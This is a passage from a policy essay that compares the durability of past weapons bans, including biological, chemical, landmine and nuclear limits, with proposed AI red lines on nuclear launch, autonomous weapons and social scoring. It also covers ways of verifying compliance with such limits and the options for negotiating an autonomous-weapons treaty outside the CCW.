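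The Soviet biological weapons programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Several plants were on standby to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. In October 1989 the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain and described the work. American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times in little more than a year to shut the programme down, without success. Russia admitted the programme's existence in 1992 and promised access to its military laboratories, but talks on the visits collapsed in 1996. Leitenberg reported in 2014 that three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

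Without inspectors, it was also harder for an innocent state to clear itself. Around 1970, American agencies used a double agent to tell the Soviet Union, falsely, that the United States still had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg doubts that this influenced Soviet policy, but Soviet officials had no inspection reports to check the story against. In September 2026, the convention's members were still negotiating over compliance and verification, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

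The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. By 2023 they had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. But Bashar al-Assad's government hid part of its arsenal. International investigators later blamed its forces for a sarin attack in 2017 and a chlorine attack in 2018, among others.

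Russia used its veto to protect Syria in the Security Council, and the convention's members waited until 2021 to suspend Syria's voting rights. Inspectors could not account for the hidden weapons until after Assad fell in December 2024. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 undeclared bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Syria's state news agency reported the destruction of a first chemical missile in November (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

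Inspections in Syria removed most of the stockpile and produced evidence against the government, whereas the Soviet programme ran for well over a decade before a defector exposed it. But inspections could not stop a ruler who had kept some weapons hidden and had a powerful ally.

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war but had no inspectors. Germany and the Western Allies still did not use gas against each other's armies in the Second World War, where people had most expected the ban to fail. Both sides had large stocks and expected retaliation. In the 1980s Iraq broke the ban by using gas against Iran, which had little ability to retaliate in kind.

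### Landmines and cluster munitions: bans without the main powers

When the CCW's parties agreed in 1996 on only modest limits for landmines, Canada invited willing governments to write a complete ban outside the CCW. They signed one 14 months later. Norway led a similar process that produced a 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel joined neither treaty.

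The landmine treaty nonetheless seems to have influenced the United States. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, writes that the country used banned mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, made no new ones, and transferred none until it supplied Ukraine in 2024. Cluster munitions also became harder to sell. Textron, an American manufacturer, stopped making them in 2016 and complained that politics had made export approvals difficult to get.

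Russia, also outside the landmine treaty, has laid mines across much of Ukraine, as Arms Control Today's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* reports. Stigma apparently restrains a government most when its allies and legislators share it, and even then the restraint may not last. On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the geographic limits on American landmine use and let commanders decide where to lay mines that deactivate themselves after a time.

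The treaties have also lost members. In March 2025 Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention, the first state to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty on 27 December 2025 and Finland followed on 10 January 2026, while Poland's exit was due on 20 February, according to the demining charity MAG. All five cited the threat from Russia. Human Rights Watch's *Leaving the landmine ban treaty puts civilians at risk* (2025) argues that the withdrawals were more about showing resolve than adding a useful defence. That may be partly true, but Finland, Lithuania and Poland also plan to manufacture mines, which would be an expensive step if they only wanted to show resolve.

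### How a state leaves, and how a limit expires

A state leaves the landmine treaty by notifying the UN Secretary-General and giving its reasons. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) explains that the withdrawal takes effect six months later, unless the state is in an armed conflict, in which case the treaty binds it until the fighting ends.

| Treaty | Notice | If the state is at war when the notice runs out |
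|---|---|---|
| Landmines; cluster munitions | Six months | It stays bound until the conflict ends |
| CCW and its protocols | One year | It stays bound until the conflict ends |
| Biological weapons | Three months, citing extraordinary events | It can leave |
| Chemical weapons | 90 days, citing extraordinary events | It can leave |

The wartime rule is meant to stop governments from dropping a ban when they are most tempted to. It also gives a state that expects an invasion a reason to leave while still at peace, which may have encouraged the five withdrawals. Ukraine was already at war, so in July 2025 it said it was suspending the treaty instead. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. The rule has kept Ukraine in the treaty, but the United Nations reports that the yearly Landmine Monitor found signs of new Ukrainian mine use in 2024 and 2025.

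A CCW protocol on autonomous weapons would have the one-year notice period and the wartime rule. States near Russia would probably consider both before joining.

Some arms limits expire without any party withdrawing. New START capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each for ten years and allowed one extension of up to five years, which they used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Perry World House says that the war in Ukraine and American concern about China's nuclear build-up were key obstacles to prolonging the limits. The treaty's inspection system was among the most detailed ever agreed, but it did not create the political will for a successor.

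Negotiators may want an AI ban to have an expiry date because the technology changes so fast, but renewal could then fall due when relations are at their worst. A ban that stays in force while its members review the definitions every few years would avoid this risk.

### Studies of many treaties at once

Single cases can mislead, so researchers have also looked for patterns across many treaties. The broadest such study, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Steven Hoffman and colleagues, 2022), collected 224 quantitative studies of treaties among three or more countries and combined the results of the 82 better ones. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on security, humanitarian crises, human rights, the environment and maritime matters had no measurable effect on average.

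*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* (Poirier and Hoffman) found that enforcement was the only design choice that seemed to help treaties outside trade and finance. Examples of enforcement include financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This fits the Syrian case, where inspectors supplied evidence but governments did little with it.

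The study also found signs that treaties negotiated among more countries achieve less, perhaps because negotiators weaken the text to get everyone to agree. The treaties had their largest effects around signing, before they were legally binding. If that is right, negotiating may itself change what governments do, which is a reason to value the CCW talks even if they never produce a protocol.

The findings are a weak guide to weapon bans. Poirier and Hoffman accept that many treaties may simply lack rigorous study, and researchers can't easily count the blinding lasers that states would have built without a ban. Governments also choose which treaties to join, so members may differ from non-members in ways that have nothing to do with the treaty. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005), part of a debate about this problem, argues that a treaty can attract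 states that already intend to comply and still restrain them afterwards.

The political scientist James Morrow compared pairs of enemies in interstate wars from 1899 to 1991 and rated each side's conduct on nine issues, such as the treatment of prisoners. According to Chilton's *Gaming the Laws of War*, Morrow found that when both states had ratified the relevant treaty, they were more likely to show restraint and more likely to retaliate in kind if one side broke it. The threat of retaliation helps make the rules work, and some of the older law openly relied on it. *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) describes rules that applied only between states that had both accepted them, and others that a state could suspend after an enemy's breach.

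Morrow's best-known example is German prison camps in the Second World War, where about 4% of Western prisoners died, compared with 57% of Soviet prisoners. The Soviet Union had not ratified the relevant treaty, but Nazi racial ideology surely explains much of the difference, so the example is weaker evidence than the wider data.

A rule is also easier to enforce when a few senior officials can control the means of breaking it, as with gas locked in a depot, than when any soldier with a rifle can break it by shooting a civilian. Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, found lower compliance on issues where individuals had more scope to break the rules. In *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (2009), he notes that states have generally followed the chemical weapons treaties, while limits on targeting civilians have generally failed.

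His data cover only wars between states up to 1991. Nearly every country has since ratified the main treaties, so an enemy can now infer much less from ratification about how a government will fight.

### Three AI lines compared

Taken together, the cases and studies suggest six factors that affect how long a ban lasts.

| Factor | AI deciding on nuclear launch | Autonomous weapons that target people | Social scoring |
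|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the banned practice | Low for most leaders; higher for one who fears losing a small arsenal | High, and rising as jamming spreads | Modest; other ways to detect fraud exist |
| Clarity of the line | Clear for a fully automatic launch, vague for machine advice | Clear in the ICRC's proposed wording | Vague in UNESCO's text, clearer in EU law |
| Ease of detection | Very low | Low | Fairly high if the score affects someone who can complain |
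| Reciprocity | Rivals share an interest but can't check each other | Possible between equal armies, if each can see what the other does | None |
| Stigma | Very strong | Strong among campaigners, untested in armies | Strong for the name, weaker for a welfare office's risk score |
| Cost of exit | Political only | No ban to leave yet; a year's notice under the CCW | High in the EU; almost none under UNESCO's text |

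The red line against letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons most resembles the ban on blinding lasers. It is narrow, governments give up little by following it, and a few people at the top control compliance. It should therefore last, and leaders' reluctance to hand over the decision protects it better than any written agreement does. But as with the ban on biological weapons, a state determined to cheat could do so for years.

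Weapons that target people are more like landmines. They are cheap and help a smaller army hold a long front against a larger one, so the governments that left the landmine treaty have the same reasons to want them. Thousands of small units would operate these drones, and each might be able to change a setting. Morrow associates such dispersed control with poor compliance. Fear of retaliation could still help if two armies held these weapons in reserve, as they held gas in 1940, but it would help far less once both were using them every day. This red line therefore seems the least likely to last in a major war, and the best time to agree on it is before such weapons become routine.

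Social scoring has no good parallel among weapon bans, because a government that scores its own citizens gives no other state a reason to retaliate in kind. Human rights treaties are a closer comparison. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign them for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them. That description would fit several supporters of UNESCO's sentence on social scoring. The EU's ban has better prospects because courts and regulators can enforce it against governments as well as companies.

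### Checking limits on software

AI models are harder to inspect than chemical weapons or missiles. An inspector can weigh and sample a stock of nerve agent and watch it being incinerated, and satellites can photograph missile silos. But an AI model is a file that its owner can copy in minutes and hide on a pocket-sized drive, so destroying one copy doesn't show that the others are gone. An inspector who has the file still may not be able to predict how the model will behave. The forbidden function may also be a small part of a legal product. For example, a drone needs much the same software to avoid a person as to attack one.

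The most promising proposals therefore check hardware, records or conduct. For the largest models, Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors could rerun parts of it to check that the results match the snapshots. Governments would track who owns the chips to prevent training on undeclared ones. In 2025, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six layers of verification, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several layers at once, but much of the technology still needs development.

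These methods suit limits on training and could support a rule that developers test the most powerful models for self-replication. They would not detect a finished model on a private server or the much smaller model inside a drone.

For autonomous weapons, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that armies keep a sealed record of each attack, including the sensor data and the operator's command. Armies would send an international body only a digital fingerprint of the record, a short code that reveals no military secrets but changes if anyone alters the file. If another state later alleged that a machine had chosen a human target, the army could open the record and the body could check it against the fingerprint.

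This is a clever answer to the secrecy problem, but it depends on an army recording the attacks it most wants to hide. A drone that has lost its radio link could not send its record home before it exploded. The army could still store the instructions it gave the drone before launch, including whether they allowed it to attack people. An investigator could compare these instructions with the wreckage and witness accounts, and treat a missing record as grounds for suspicion. This would provide much less certainty than New START did, but it would be better than relying on a ministry's denial.

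Checking compliance with a ban on social scoring requires no new technology of this kind. A person who loses a benefit can demand reasons, and a court can order an audit of the software. This method depends on independent courts, so it works worst in countries that lack them, which is also where scoring is likely to be most abusive.

### A treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW

Bruun and colleagues named two alternatives to the CCW, the General Assembly and a process outside the UN. They expected the appeal of these alternatives to depend on what the CCW's parties agreed by the end of 2026. The new mandate doesn't promise a treaty, which strengthens the case for negotiating elsewhere, but it also gives cautious governments a reason to wait.

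Talks under the UN General Assembly would be open to every state, including opponents, and could decide by vote. States negotiated the nuclear ban treaty this way in 2017, without any of the nuclear powers. Organisers of talks outside the UN could limit participation to governments that accept the goal, as Canada did for the landmine ban. Those talks would probably be faster and produce a stricter text, but supporters would have a weaker case that the result represents the world's governments.

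Supporters of a treaty without the main powers can point to how much the landmine treaty achieved without them. Governments that want a ban on targeting people could write a full one into such a treaty and restore the rule against making and transferring illegal weapons, which the CCW's experts deleted. The treaty could restrain police forces and arms buyers in dozens of countries, and might make banks and component suppliers wary of the trade. Peter Herby, a disarmament consultant, told the UNODA webinar that the CCW's consensus requirement resembles the practice of Cold War talks on strategic weapons and may no longer suit rules for protecting civilians.

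Opponents reasonably reply that autonomous drones matter more to armies than landmines did in 1997. The United States could give up mines almost everywhere except Korea, but it regards autonomy as central to future wars. Ukraine and its neighbours would probably stay out of the treaty. Its members might then be mainly states that had no plans to build the weapons, and negotiating it could draw diplomats away from the only talks on this subject that include Russia and the United States.

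Campaigners would also find it harder to stigmatize violators. A charity worker who digs up a landmine can photograph it, identify the maker and embarrass the government that laid it, but drone wreckage rarely proves that software chose the victim. Without some system of records, compliance with the treaty would be hard to verify, which is also the main weakness of the ban on biological weapons.

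On balance, the case for a treaty outside the CCW is good, provided its supporters expect it to slow the spread of these weapons rather than stop their use in Ukraine. Countries that make drones or their components would be its most valuable members, so the organisers should find out what those governments would accept before settling the text. The fear of losing the CCW talks seems overstated, because governments can attend both. Waiting until 2028 also has a drawback, since every army that adopts these weapons in the meantime will have something to give up.
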